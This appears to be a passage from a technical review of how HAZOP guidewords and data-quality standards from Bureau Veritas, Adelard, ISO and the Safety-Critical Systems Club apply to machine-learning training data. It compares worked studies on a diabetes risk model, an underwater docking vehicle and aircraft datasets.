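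A dataset can also pass on coverage but fail the Bureau Veritas condition. Suppose a second dataset has images of all nine combinations but lacks the position for 6,000 images, or 3% of the required values. Developers could meet the condition by estimating the missing positions from neighbouring images, but some estimates would be wrong, so the data would have more errors in exchange for fewer gaps.

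Bureau Veritas might still reject the first dataset under its separate dimension of "real-world representation," which calls for data from diverse operational and environmental scenarios and should expose the lack of night images. But if people pass on the word "complete" without its definition, a supplier could truthfully certify that the images are complete, and a shipowner could take this to mean that they include fog at night.

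Adelard uses both meanings of completeness. Under integrity, it describes data with missing features as "incomplete", but in the next principle it uses completeness to mean how well the data cover the operating range. In Article 10, the phrase "in view of the intended purpose" suggests coverage, since a system intended for night use needs night data, but the placement of "complete" beside "free of errors" suggests an absence of missing values. The article does not settle which meaning applies, so a cautious developer would check both and report them separately. A guideword worksheet should also treat "coverage" and "missingness" as separate parameters.

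### Data defects recorded as hazards

Bureau Veritas also lists data "hazards" in an appendix, with their causes, consequences and safeguards. The list resembles a HAZOP worksheet without guidewords. For wrong labels, for example, the causes are unqualified annotators and annotation errors, and the safeguards are qualified staff and cross-checking.

Many of these entries would be classed as data defects in a worksheet that reserves "hazard" for a state of the whole system. Others mix up stages of the causal chain. Overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones, is listed as a hazard caused by too little data. In a guideword study, the shortage would be the deviation and overfitting its consequence. Another row lists "lack of dataset version control" as both cause and consequence, so readers can't learn from it what could go wrong. Too much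 data and too little data both appear under "insufficient data analysis and preprocessing", although a team using the guidewords "more" and "less" would examine them separately.

The chains of events in the data table mostly end with a model that performs poorly, and a few end with stolen data or legal trouble. The table includes no collisions or groundings because the guidelines exclude the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems. The guidelines can help a team find weaknesses in data, but the team needs a separate analysis of the ship to learn which weaknesses could lead to such accidents.

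In March 2026 Adelard, a consultancy with long experience of nuclear safety, recommended analysing the whole system before the AI component. It considered the adaptation of HAZOP unfinished, and called for research into how far the method can be applied to systems containing AI and for a broad set of guidewords covering the ways such systems fail.

ISO 14971 is the general risk-management standard for medical devices, and ISO has drafted guidance on applying it to machine learning. The first final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), went to a vote in August 2025. The second, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), went to a vote from February to May 2026. The second draft excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, and it adds no requirements to ISO 14971. Its twelve defined terms include bias but not completeness or representativeness.

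The draft is more useful on who should do the analysis. It recommends a team that knows the training and test data, their quality and what they mean in clinical practice. The team should include people who understand model development, software testing, how clinicians use the device, and the clinical workflow. Such a team is close to a HAZOP team, and its clinical knowledge matters as much for the data as for the device. For example, a data scientist can see that a blood-pressure reading is missing, but a nurse may know that staff skip the reading when a patient is too ill to move.

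### Fixed thresholds or the developer's judgement

Article 10, Bureau Veritas and Adelard set no numerical threshold for datasets. Bureau Veritas tells developers and operators to define their own conditions for data quality, set acceptance criteria or thresholds for each preprocessing step, and justify them. Adelard asks for a documented technical justification of how developers selected and prepared the data. For the finished model, Bureau Veritas gives example thresholds, such as an accuracy of at least 0.90.

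With a measure of the kind that ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers, two teams can count missing values in the same way and compare their results. They need a separate threshold to decide how many missing values are too many.

Fixed thresholds would let an inspector check the data without having to accept the developer's reasoning, and competitors would face the same test. A developer who sets its own threshold has an incentive to choose one that its existing data already meet, particularly if new data would cost millions. Bureau Veritas recognises a related conflict of interest where a company supplies both the model and its training data, and in one of its examples an independent team reviews the data.

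But a single number would suit few uses. A 2% rate of wrong labels might be harmless in a system that sorts photographs of cargo and unacceptable in one that detects people in the water. Coverage percentages are even harder to compare between teams that divide the operating domain differently. A threshold for representativeness could also penalise the developer who deliberately added leaks. Adelard's more basic objection is that nobody understands well enough how data and learning algorithms combine to produce a model's behaviour. It would therefore be challenging, "if not impossible", to show that meeting the data requirements is enough to meet the component's requirements.

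Another weakness is that a required average can hide poor individual results. In a worked example, Bureau Veritas requires a mean score of at least 0.75 for how closely a model's outlines match the true ones. The model passes with a mean of 0.77, although its lowest score is 0.69. Similarly, a dataset could cover 95% of conditions but omit those in which the ship is most likely to hit something.

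In Japan's guidance for petroleum and chemical plants, the required quality rises with the risk (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, 2021). A developer first decides what the whole system must achieve, then assigns the machine-learning component one of four levels for avoiding risk and one of three for performance. These two levels determine which of three levels of internal quality, including data quality, the component must reach. Higher levels require larger and more varied training data.

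The guidelines illustrate this with a model that checks a plant's sensor readings for early signs of trouble. They provisionally place it at risk level 0.1 and performance level 1, which gives the lowest level of internal quality. For "coverage of datasets", the developer must then sample normal operation exhaustively but need not include any abnormal data. That can work if the model learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. However, Adelard advises that data should cover the entire input domain, including accidents and sensor failures, so a dataset without abnormal data would not meet its advice.

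Grading ties the effort to the risk, unlike a universal threshold or unguided judgement. It still depends on the developer choosing the right level, because a level set too low would also allow gaps in the data.

For missing values and wrong labels, a numerical limit chosen for the particular system seems reasonable, because a team can count missing values and estimate the rate of wrong labels from a sample. Coverage needs a written argument as well as a limit. ISO advises medical-device developers to set the acceptance criteria for a device at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the choice. The same precaution would suit both kinds of data criteria, because a team that has already counted 3% of values as missing could easily decide that 5% is acceptable.

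## Guidewords written for safety-related data in general

AMLAS, Article 10 and the texts from Bureau Veritas and Adelard all list properties that data should have, but none provides guidewords for finding out how a dataset could lose those properties. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, academics and regulators, provides such guidewords. According to the club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, its working group on data first met in January 2013 and produced a first draft of its guidance a year later.

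Version 3.7 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2025) pairs 23 data properties with guidewords. Version 4.0 (2026) has 24 properties and comes in three volumes, covering requirements, practical advice and background. The first volume has no guideword table, and the second includes two chapters on AI and machine learning. Version 4.0 was still the current edition in June 2026.

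The guidance covers any data that safety depends on, such as the positions of railway signals or of wrecks on a sea chart. Data for training models is only one of 25 categories in version 3.7, so the guidewords are general, and a team has to work out what each one means for a set of labelled images.

### Loss of a property as the deviation

In an ordinary HAZOP, parameters such as pressure are neutral, so "more" and "less" are both worth trying. The Club's parameters are desirable properties, and most of its guidewords describe ways of losing them. Under integrity, for example, the team considers loss of integrity, then partial loss, and so on. What counts as a loss depends on the data's intended use, so the team still needs written data requirements.

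The table uses 13 guidewords, though no property uses all of them. Most have a rough equivalent in the IEC standard. "Loss" resembles "no", "partial loss" resembles "part of", and "incorrect" resembles "other than". "Too early", "too late" and "loss of sequence" cover time and order. The IEC guideword "reverse" has no equivalent in the table, so a team would have to think of swapped red and green labels under the vaguer "incorrect".

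Some pairs, such as "incorrect completeness" and "multiple accuracy", could mean several things, though "partial loss of completeness" is clear enough. The Club does not give an example deviation for each pair. It lists "considerations" for each property, which are mostly near-synonyms. For completeness they are "whole, complete, entire, finished, done, stable, qualified, certified". Such a list may help start a discussion, but a newcomer would not learn from it what to look for in a folder of photographs.

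### Four properties applied to a training set

The deviations below are invented examples for the traffic-light model, whose developers want at least 5,000 images of each signal colour, by day, at night and in rain. The properties and guidewords come from the Club.

| Property | Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: nothing is missing or lost | Partial loss | A failed upload has removed 3,000 of the 15,000 images |
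| Completeness | Insufficient | No images show rain at night |
| Fidelity: the data match the real thing they describe | Incorrect | Amber lamps in simulated images look almost red |
| Fidelity | Too late | Many images show a type of lamp that is no longer in use |
| Timeliness: the data are as up to date as required | Partial loss | A third of the images predate a new signal design |
| Goldilocks: neither too much data nor too little | Too little | The dataset has 60 red lights |
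| Goldilocks | Too much | Two million near-identical frames come from one junction |
| Goldilocks | Spurious | The camera's test pattern appears among the images |

This scheme defines completeness mainly in terms of missing data. A team that used only "loss" and "partial loss" would probably look for absent files and empty fields. "Insufficient" is the guideword most likely to lead the team to consider coverage, provided someone asks what the data is insufficient for.

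Fidelity, which the Club also calls representation, is the heading closest to representativeness. Its definition concerns how well data map to "the real-world entity", which suggests checking whether each image looks like a real traffic light. A dataset could pass that check on every image and still contain too few night scenes. "Representative" and "typical" appear only among the considerations in the detailed table. A team working from the concise table, which omits the considerations, could easily overlook how the data are distributed.

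Timeliness has only two guidewords, "loss" and "partial loss", although "too early" and "too late" appear under a dozen other properties. "Too late" would add little, because data that have lost timeliness are already late. "Too early" would be useful, because data can be up to date and still be exported too soon. For example, if a hospital exports its records before the biopsy results arrive, some patients with cancer will be labelled healthy.

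The Goldilocks property is named after the folk tale about porridge that is neither too hot nor too cold. It has eight guidewords, more than most properties, but it doesn't fit training sets well because the Club was thinking mainly of communication links. Too many messages can overwhelm a receiver, whereas surplus training images usually just take up storage and computing time. The Club says the property may also matter where people review data. This applies to labelling, because annotators given two million frames may check few of them carefully.

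### Where a wrong label belongs

None of the properties is specific to labels, so a labelling mistake can fit several of them. If an annotator marks a red light as green, the team could record the mistake under integrity, because the data are not "correct, true and unaltered". It could also use accuracy, whose considerations include "true" and "correct", or fidelity, because the label does not match the actual light. If a second annotator marks the same light as red, consistency could also apply, because the two labels disagree.

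Version 4.0 makes this harder by defining integrity in more than one way. Its list of properties keeps the wording "correct, true and unaltered", but its glossary adds definitions from aviation rules, one of which requires only that nothing has corrupted or altered a data element since its original entry. A label that the annotator entered wrongly and nobody has changed since fails the first definition but meets the second. The aviation definition suits a surveyed runway position, where the usual worry is that someone will corrupt a correct value while copying it, but errors in labels are often made at the original entry.

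The Club's catalogue of accidents shows how hard it is to classify a wrong value. Two of its cases involve Qantas flights in 2014. In one, staff made two data-entry errors, and the aircraft took off 10 tonnes heavier than the crew's calculation assumed. The Club lists this case under integrity and verifiability. In the other, default settings recorded children as adults, so the weight used for the aircraft was also wrong. The Club lists this case under completeness and fidelity, but not integrity or accuracy, even though recording a child as an adult is very close to a labelling error.

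### Overlaps and conflicting definitions

One defect can fall under even more headings. In 2020 an Excel file cut off England's Covid-19 test results after 65,536 records, and the Club lists integrity, completeness, timeliness, availability and fidelity as the affected properties. All five are defensible, since the missing results were also late and unavailable to the people who needed them, but a team working through the table in order would find the same fault five times.

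The Club has a second table that matches common data problems with the properties they threaten. Incompleteness and falsification each threaten all 23 properties, so the table doesn't help in deciding which to check first. Bias threatens 12. The word "unbiased" also appears among the considerations for integrity, accuracy and fidelity, so three engineers could reasonably put the same biased dataset on three different lines of a worksheet.

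Overlap between properties is of some help during a search, because a team that misses a fault under one property has another chance to find it under the next. It does more harm afterwards, when somebody counts entries by property to decide where to spend money, because five entries for one truncated file would look like five problems.

Inconsistent definitions are a worse fault, because two people can check different things and believe they have checked the same one. The clearest case is accuracy, which Version 4.0 defines in its list of properties as having "sufficient detail for its intended use" and in its glossary as closeness to a true value. Suppose two images of a red light are labelled "traffic light" and "green". The label "traffic light" is true but lacks the detail the model needs, so it fails the list's definition. The label "green" has enough detail but is false, so it fails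 the glossary's definition. The list's definition is also hard to separate from resolution, which concerns the smallest difference that the data can represent.

Goldilocks has a similar inconsistency within version 3.7. The main list defines it by quantity alone, but the detailed guideword table adds that the data must arrive "at the right time", so late data fall under Goldilocks only in the table. Explainability, the ability to explain the data to those who need to understand them, has ten guidewords in the concise table and eight in the detailed one, which omits "too early" and "too late".

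The Club uses "accessibility" to mean that data are visible only to people who should see them, which most readers would call confidentiality. Under this definition, a training set that anyone can download may have lost accessibility, so a team that relied on the everyday meaning could misread the guideword.

A team can still use the table by choosing one definition for each property and writing it at the top of the worksheet. The choice matters most for integrity and accuracy, because those two definitions determine whether anyone checks the labels.

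### The number of pairs to examine

Every guideword with every property would give 13 × 23 = 299 pairs. The Club has removed more than half, leaving 132 in the concise table and 130 in the detailed one. That is manageable for one dataset, but a pipeline has several nodes. With the eight steps from collection to deployment, and an assumed three minutes for each pair, the time adds up:

- All 23 properties: 132 × 8 = 1,056 pairs, or about 53 hours.
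- The four properties worked through above: 21 × 8 = 168 pairs, or about 8 hours.

Few teams would spend 53 hours on the first list, and their attention would fail long before the end. Going straight to the second list is also risky, because some properties that seem unlikely to matter do. "Suppression", for example, applies to data that nobody should use again. It matters for a training set if a hospital withdraws a batch of faulty scans and a copy remains in the training folder.

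A reasonable compromise would be to consider all 132 pairs once, for the dataset as a whole, and then apply only the properties that matter most at each step. With the same four properties, this comes to 300 pairs, or about 15 hours. The Club describes its lists as non-exhaustive and expects users to adapt them, but for machine learning it advises considering every property.

### Failures that the guidewords missed

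There is little evidence on how well these guidewords work. The most useful is a footnote about a 2020 HAZOP that used them. The facilitator realised that the team had missed two kinds of failure mode: system overload, and what happens when a system correctly detects and rejects bad data but has to keep doing so for a long time.

The Club illustrates overload with a high-speed data link that connected several safety-critical systems. A faulty transmitter filled the link with random noise. The receivers checked every message for errors, but the designers had assumed that errors would be occasional. With so much noise, several false messages passed the checks every second, and the resulting behaviour was potentially lethal. A 16-bit check lets through roughly one random message in 65,536, so if a link carried 200,000 random messages a second (an invented figure), about three would pass every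 second.

Version 4.0 lists Goldilocks among its recently added properties and cites the data-link case and the 2020 HAZOP in footnotes. The Club made it a separate property because of real incidents and the importance of data sizing. "Too much" directly prompts a team to consider overload. A team can reach prolonged rejection only indirectly, through "too little" or the loss of some other property. Prolonged rejection can also occur in a data pipeline. For example, a filter that discards blurred photographs may be right about every one and still remove nearly all the images taken in heavy rain.

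The footnote shows that a trained team can go through this table and overlook serious failures. It comes from the group that wrote the guidewords, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. It does not include the number of failure modes the team missed or what a different method would have found. Adding a guideword each time someone discovers a missed failure improves the table for the next team, but it lengthens the meeting and cannot help with a kind of failure that nobody has yet encountered.

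Version 4.0 added clarity to the list, which applies when the people who need data may not know that the data exist or where to find them. An example would be a folder of night-time images that the developers have never heard of. Clarity has no row in the 2025 guideword table, so a team that combines the two documents has to choose its own guidewords for it.

Version 4.0 also places less emphasis on guidewords than its history might suggest. Anyone claiming conformity must identify risks, link them to data properties and describe the process used, but need not use a HAZOP. The requirements call for a "data-focussed" functional failure analysis to examine how the loss of key properties could endanger people. Functional failure analysis examines how each function of a system could fail and with what effect. The Club leaves further development of the data-focussed version to future work.

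### Advice on machine-learning data

Version 3.7 keeps an appendix on machine learning that the Safety-Critical Systems Club added in an earlier edition, but the appendix does not adapt the guidewords to training data. Like Adelard, the Club warns that data from normal operation may contain few or no hazardous events. It adds that staging such events may be too dangerous or expensive, and that if the test data also lack them, the measured error will not reveal the model's weakness.

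The Club suggests simulation and artificial data as partial remedies. It warns that simulated data may be unrealistic, and that adding many rare events could make the model perform worse in everyday conditions. It also advises developers to include realistic sensor faults in the training data, based on how the sensors are likely to fail.

Another recommendation is to keep training and validation data separate in origin as well as content. Two datasets can have no images in common and still share a simulator, a location or a processing tool. If the simulator draws amber lamps too red, the model will learn the wrong colour and then pass a validation test that contains the same mistake. None of the 23 properties directly covers this independence between datasets, because each property describes only one dataset.

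The appendix also uses "validation data" to mean the set used to independently verify the finished model, not the set developers check against during training. A safety engineer and a developer could therefore agree to protect the validation data but mean different files.

On quantity, the Club asks what size of training set is best but does not answer, except to suggest that developers might remove redundant values that do not improve the training. It acknowledges that it is difficult to quantify whether data are sufficient.

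### Rating and treating the risk

After identifying a risk, the team gives the data an assurance level, which sets how rigorously the team must show that the data have the relevant properties. The level combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. To estimate likelihood, the team rates up to five characteristics as high, medium or low: how directly the data could lead to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect and correct errors. It uses the lowest applicable rating as the likelihood.

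This rule could badly underrate training data. A pedestrian detector depends completely on its training set, so the data gets a high rating for dependence. But the data can hurt someone only after a developer has trained a model, built it into a car and put the car on the road. The Club gives a low rating for directness where harm could come only through "lengthy and indirect routes". Since the lowest rating sets the likelihood, a team could rate the likelihood as low for almost any training set, however dangerous the finished product.

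The Club warns against following the method rigidly and lets teams adapt it if they record the change. For training data, one sensible change would be to rate directness from the model's output, as if the defect had already produced a wrong answer. The many steps between a dataset and an accident offer little protection if nobody checks for that defect along the way.

The tables of remedies also need adapting, because they match detailed techniques to five categories of data that don't include machine-learning data. The Club encourages users to add categories. A shorter list of general measures applies to any system. It includes recording where data came from, restricting who can edit it, and documenting its context and suitability for use, which the Club highly recommends at every assurance level.

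## Guideword studies of training data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club wrote its guidewords for all kinds of data and left machine-learning teams to adapt them. Three works from 2022 and 2023 apply hazard analysis to training data. One examines the patient records behind a medical predictor, another examines an underwater vehicle and the data used to train its camera system, and the third proposes starting the analysis before data collection.

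### Patient records for a diabetes model

*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension (high blood pressure). A clinician sees the prediction, talks to the patient and decides on treatment. A patient wrongly rated as high risk may take drugs with harmful side effects, while one wrongly rated as low risk may have untreated hypertension that leads to a heart attack or stroke.

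The training data came from Connected Bradford, a database of health records from a city in northern England. The training data had more than 42,000 rows, one for each visit, and more than 14,000 features, such as test results and clinical observations. A typical feature was missing more than half of its values, because clinics record different things and patients skip appointments.

Examining every feature was infeasible. The team found a use for eight guidewords, so with three minutes for each pair, the figure assumed in the previous section, the time would be:

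- All 14,000 features: 14,000 × 8 = 112,000 pairs, or about 5,600 hours.
- Twenty features: 20 × 8 = 160 pairs, or about 8 hours.

Training a model on all 14,000 features would also have needed a lot of computing and might not have produced anything meaningful. The team therefore kept the 20 most frequent features related to type 2 diabetes, estimated missing values, trained the model, and ranked the features by their influence on its predictions. Body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, ranked highest, and the published worksheet covers it.

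This made the analysis manageable, but it probably hid some defects. Choosing the most frequent features leaves out those with the most missing data. A test that clinics ordered for only one patient in fifty would be unlikely to reach the list, even if it mattered greatly for those patients. The ranking also came from a model trained on the data being examined, so a defect that masks a feature's importance could keep that feature off the worksheet. Ryan Conmy and colleagues accept that a larger set might reveal causes of hypertension that nobody had considered, but leave this to further research.

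The diabetes team wanted a method that starts from data defects and works up to their effects, which ruled out fault trees. The team also considered SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. However, Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, had found SHARD better suited to single values, and the team was interested in quantities of data. It therefore used the standard HAZOP guidewords and treated the movement of data into training as the "flow".

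| Guideword | Reading in the diabetes study |
|---|---|
| No or not | A feature, or a set of features, is missing |
| Less | There are fewer examples of a feature than good performance needs |
| More | The data are biased, for example by too many patients from one group |
| Part of | Some data are missing and the team must compensate for them |
| Early or before | A feature is present but out of date by the time hypertension appears |
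| Late or after | The patient's data may come from too late in the illness to help with prediction |
| Reverse | The patient gets the opposite diagnosis, a false positive or false negative |
| Instead | Developers use the wrong feature |
| As well as | No interpretation |

The reading of "reverse" describes a model error instead of a deviation in the data, which is the beginner's mistake that Primatech warns about. A better reading would be a reversed label, such as a patient with hypertension recorded as not having it. This would also cover wrong labels, which none of the other readings does.

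The team could also have given "as well as" a meaning. They noticed that hypertension may cause some of the influential features, which would make those features poor predictors. For example, a prescription for blood-pressure tablets would let a model identify patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. The record would then contain evidence of the diagnosis as well as the intended predictors. Ashmore and colleagues call this leakage, and a team that leaves "as well as" blank has no prompt to look for it.

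### The body-mass-index worksheet

The published extract has six rows. The table below shortens them and leaves out the remedies.

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No or not | The data include no one from a certain ethnic group | The clinics had few or no such patients | The model is poorly trained for a group at higher genetic risk |
| Part of | Some BMI values are missing | Clinics record BMI inconsistently | The estimated values bias the model, which does badly at high or low BMI |
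| More | Too many patients have a high BMI | Most patients examined had a high BMI | Predictions are less accurate at low BMI |
| More | One ethnic group is over-represented | The model over-diagnoses patients from other groups | A group predisposed to hypertension dominates the data |
| Early or before, with more | BMI values are out of date by the time of diagnosis | The database is out of date, or samples come from the wrong part of the patient's history | The model underestimates the likelihood of hypertension |
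| Instead | BMI is no longer the most important feature for some distributions of the data | The model's performance is an outlier | The prediction is wrong |

In the row on the over-represented ethnic group, the cause and effect are swapped. Over-diagnosis is what the model does after training, so it cannot explain why one group dominates the data. Switching the two entries would make the row sensible, but it would still lack a real cause, because "one group dominates the data" only repeats the deviation. The cause might be that the group makes up most of the local population, or that people from other groups attend less often. Better outreach could improve attendance, but if the cause is the local population, the developers would need records from another city.

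The worksheet's row on out-of-date BMI includes only the case where the model underestimates the risk, and does not state whether patients gained or lost weight. If they lost weight before diagnosis, the old records link hypertension to a higher BMI than they had, and the model could miss patients who are now at the lower weight. If they gained weight, the records link hypertension to a lower BMI than they had, and the model could overestimate the risk and raise false alarms.

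The final row, on "instead", describes the behaviour of the model and no deviation in the data at all.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to correct in a review, and the exercise is still useful. Its main strength is that the remedies extend beyond the dataset. Ryan Conmy and colleagues reviewed earlier work on missing medical data, which had tried to maximise the model's performance. In their own worksheet, they also consider what the clinician could do. They suggest showing the clinician similar patients from the training data, so that someone treating an unusual patient can see how few similar cases the model has learned from. All six rows of the worksheet include the clinician's conversation with the patient as a remedy.

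Some of the remedies may not work in practice. In four rows, the remedy is for an expert to review the database by hand, which the team admits would be difficult at this size without some automation. Confidentiality rules would also require developers to anonymise the similar patients, which might remove the details that make them useful. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a missing value can itself be a warning, because patients may miss appointments when they are ill with something else. Filling the gap with an estimate, the worksheet's main remedy for "part of", could hide that warning.

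### An underwater vehicle at three levels

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) divide the system into three levels and carry out a HAZOP on each, whereas the diabetes study covered only one level, the data entering training. They call the method HILLS and demonstrate it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle's camera records images, software prepares them, an object detector called YOLO locates the dock, and another program plans the path.

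- The system level has nodes for the user, the hardware and data transmission.
- The ML-lifecycle level has nodes for data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings, deployment and localisation.
- The inner-ML level has nodes for the functions inside the model, such as extracting features from an image.

Qi and colleagues start at the system level, where one deviation is "no action". This can occur when the camera sends no data. The current then pushes the vehicle off course, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. The team uses "hazard" only for problems at this level and calls problems at the other two levels "latent hazards".

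These are the published rows for the three nodes that handle training data:

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Annotators make mistakes | Check the labels; keep reliability for critical objects above X |
| Labelling | Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | The data are incomplete | The same two measures |
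| Preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Data cleaning is incomplete | Check the consistency of values |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Someone has contaminated the input | Use the data's provenance to detect contamination |

The entries are short, and some give a team little useful detail. X is not given a value, and the cause for preprocessing restates the deviation. The only deviation under data collection is an attack, so these rows would not prompt a team to ask whether the images include murky water or a damaged dock. The paper's tables are extracts from the project's full analysis, which is in an online repository.

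HILLS adds five guidewords for the two machine-learning levels:

- "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value.
- "Invalid" means an invalid value or flow of data, which may conflict with other components.
- "Incomplete" means an incomplete data value.
- "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data.
- "Incapable" means that nobody can label part of the data.

"Incapable" is the most useful addition. Suppose silt hides the dock in some photographs. An annotator who guesses its position produces a label that no reviewer can confirm or correct, so the usual remedy of checking labels again would not help. The developers need to discard the image, mark it as unlabellable or get the position from another sensor. A team using only "wrong" could easily miss this difference, and even Qi and colleagues list the same safeguards for both deviations.

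The other additions overlap with existing guidewords. "Wrong" means much the same as IEC's "other than", and "incomplete" is close to "part of", which HILLS redefines as an incomplete structure, definition or setting. "Perturbed" implies a cause. A label changed from "dock" to "rock" is "perturbed" if an attacker changed it, but "wrong" if a tired annotator mistyped it. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a team looking at it may be unable to tell which guideword applies.

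HILLS also redefines "less" as a smaller amount of data and "more" as a large amount. The guideword "more" needs a comparison with the intended amount, which the new definition omits. None of the published rows about data uses either word.

### Linking levels by shared guidewords

The team needs a way to trace a bad label to a lost vehicle across three separate worksheets. Qi and colleagues propose starting from the guidewords. If the same guideword appears at two levels, the deviation at the higher level may be the main reason for the latent hazard at the lower one. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share the word "no", so the team should consider whether one causes the other. The rule also applies when one guideword includes the other, as "no" includes "part of", or when their meanings are similar, as with "invalid" and "incompatible".

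The direction of the rule is odd. A team that applied it literally would look for the cause of a wrong label in the vehicle's movements, even though the data are labelled before the vehicle exists. Qi and colleagues write elsewhere that inaccurate labelling can lower the model's accuracy and that problems in the lifecycle can explain hazards at the system level. This puts the cause at the lower level, as one would expect with a data defect.

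Reversing the rule would not fix it. In the published tables, "wrong value" at the system level results from a hardware breakdown and leads to a loss of communication. It shares a guideword with "wrong label", but a mislabelled photograph does not cause a hardware breakdown. The rule also misses plausible links between deviations with different guidewords. If annotators have often labelled the dock as rock, the detector may fail to find it and the vehicle may do nothing, so "wrong label" can lead to "no action".

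Qi and colleagues say that the rule works only in the ideal case where the wording is identical, since experts may choose different guidewords for the same cause, and that other cases need another method. But the counterexamples above would still hold if every expert used the same vocabulary, because a guideword describes a kind of departure, such as an absence or a substitution, and one kind often causes another. In a refinery, a jammed valve that gives "less flow" can produce "more temperature". Shared guidewords may suggest a few links to discuss, but a team has to establish each link from knowledge of the system.

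HILLS also includes a sketch of a numerical link that uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect events that depend on one another, and each event has a table of probabilities given the events that lead to it. In the published fragment, one threat leads to two causes, one at the lifecycle level and one inside the model, and one safeguard applies to two causes. If the safeguard turns out to work badly, an analyst can use the network to revise the probabilities of both causes it applies to.

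An invented calculation shows how such a network would apply to data. Assume that an attack takes place, that poisoned images enter the collected data with a probability of 0.10, and that a provenance check misses them with a probability of 0.20:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The chance that poisoned images reach training is then 2%. If the check misses them with a probability of 0.40, the chance doubles to 4%. The result depends on this miss probability, which somebody has to supply and nobody has measured for most data defects. The probabilities in the HILLS fragment are also illustrative. The fragment covers security threats at the two lower levels and includes no system hazard, because Qi and colleagues found abstract concepts at higher levels hard to turn into variables. They describe the practical use of these networks in HILLS as an open challenge.

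### Analysing the data before collection

Both these studies looked at systems that already had data or a design. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, want to do the analysis before data is collected, so that it can influence what developers collect. They aim to certify machine learning for aircraft. Three of the four work at a US Army aviation and missile centre, and the other works for an engineering contractor.

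They object to how developers usually judge whether a dataset is adequate, which is to count the samples with each attribute and compare the totals with expected numbers. This treats every shortage as equally important. For a landing system, a shortfall of 500 images of a dry runway at noon might do no harm, while a shortfall of 50 images of a runway under snow could be dangerous.

Their alternative, data hazard analysis, has roughly these steps:

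1. Engineers gather the hazard assessment of the whole system, the data requirements and the plan for data sources.
2. They list how each attribute, source or signal in the data could fail, and what each failure would do to the model.
3. Developers use the results to give priority to the attributes that matter most for safety.
4. After collection, the team compares the dataset with the list. It fills gaps with synthetic data or, for instance, places a new requirement on another part of the system.
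5. The team records any remaining gaps and brings them to the attention of the certification authority.

For the second step, Carter and colleagues suggest failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), although they say other techniques may be more suitable. An FMEA starts with a list of ways each item can fail and works out the effect of each failure on the next level up. Unlike guidewords, it does not supply prompts for finding the failures, so a team that has never thought of snow could complete an FMEA without including it. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving lorry company Torc, also adapts FMEA to machine learning. It refers to ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard that describes the need to analyse the training process.

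Carter and colleagues use part of CV-HAZOP, a public checklist of possible hazards in computer vision, as their example. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe how nine computer vision experts spent a year creating the checklist by applying guidewords to a general model of how cameras and software interpret a scene. It initially listed more than 900 possible hazards and had 1,469 entries by 2023. Each entry in the table that Carter and colleagues borrow gives a location in the process, a guideword, the consequences and the risk.

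CV-HAZOP was designed for test data, and most of its guidewords describe difficulties in the world rather than defects in a dataset. For example, an entry might concern strong reflections from a wet road. The corresponding data deviation is that the dataset contains no images of such reflections. The checklist is therefore useful for checking coverage, since the data should probably include examples of each relevant entry. It is much less help in finding clear photographs that have the wrong label or appear in both the training and test sets.

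The borrowed table also omits each entry's probability and expected effect on the machine-learning model, which the proposal needs most. Carter and colleagues say that further steps would add the effect and, where data allow, the probability. Without the expected effect, an engineer cannot use the table to decide whether snow matters more than glare for a particular aircraft. They fairly describe the proposal as a way to start a discussion among safety engineers.

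The proposal's main advantage is its timing, because a team that can still choose where to point its cameras can easily act on what it finds. A hospital working from twenty years of existing records has fewer choices, though it could still use the list to decide which patients the model should not be used for.

### Comparing the pairs

The table lists the two worked studies alongside the Club's general guidewords. It omits Carter and colleagues because they propose no guideword-parameter pairs of their own for data. The HILLS column covers the definitions and extracts in Qi and colleagues' paper.

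| Meaning | Safety-Critical Systems Club | Ryan Conmy and colleagues | HILLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Insufficient" completeness | "No or not": an ethnic group is absent | None |
| Missingness | "Loss" or "partial loss" of completeness | "Part of": BMI values are partly missing | "Incomplete" data value |
| Representativeness | Nearest: "incorrect" fidelity | "More": a patient group is over-represented | None |
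| Label correctness | No specific pair; "loss" of integrity can apply | None; "reverse" concerns predictions | "Wrong" label; "incapable" label |
| Timeliness | "Loss" or "partial loss" of timeliness | "Early or before": BMI is out of date | None |
| Quantity | "Too little" or "too much" under Goldilocks | "Less": too few examples of a feature | "Less" or "more" data |
| Unwanted correlation | None | None | None |
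| Leakage between splits | None | None | None |

Of the two worked studies, the diabetes study has pairs for every aspect of which patients are in the data, but none for wrong labels. HILLS is strongest on labels, but its published extracts have nothing on coverage, representativeness or timeliness. This may reflect the data each team had, since a clinic's records already include diagnoses, whereas someone has to draw every outline in an underwater photograph. A team that used only one of the lists would probably miss a whole class of defects, and combining them would take little effort.

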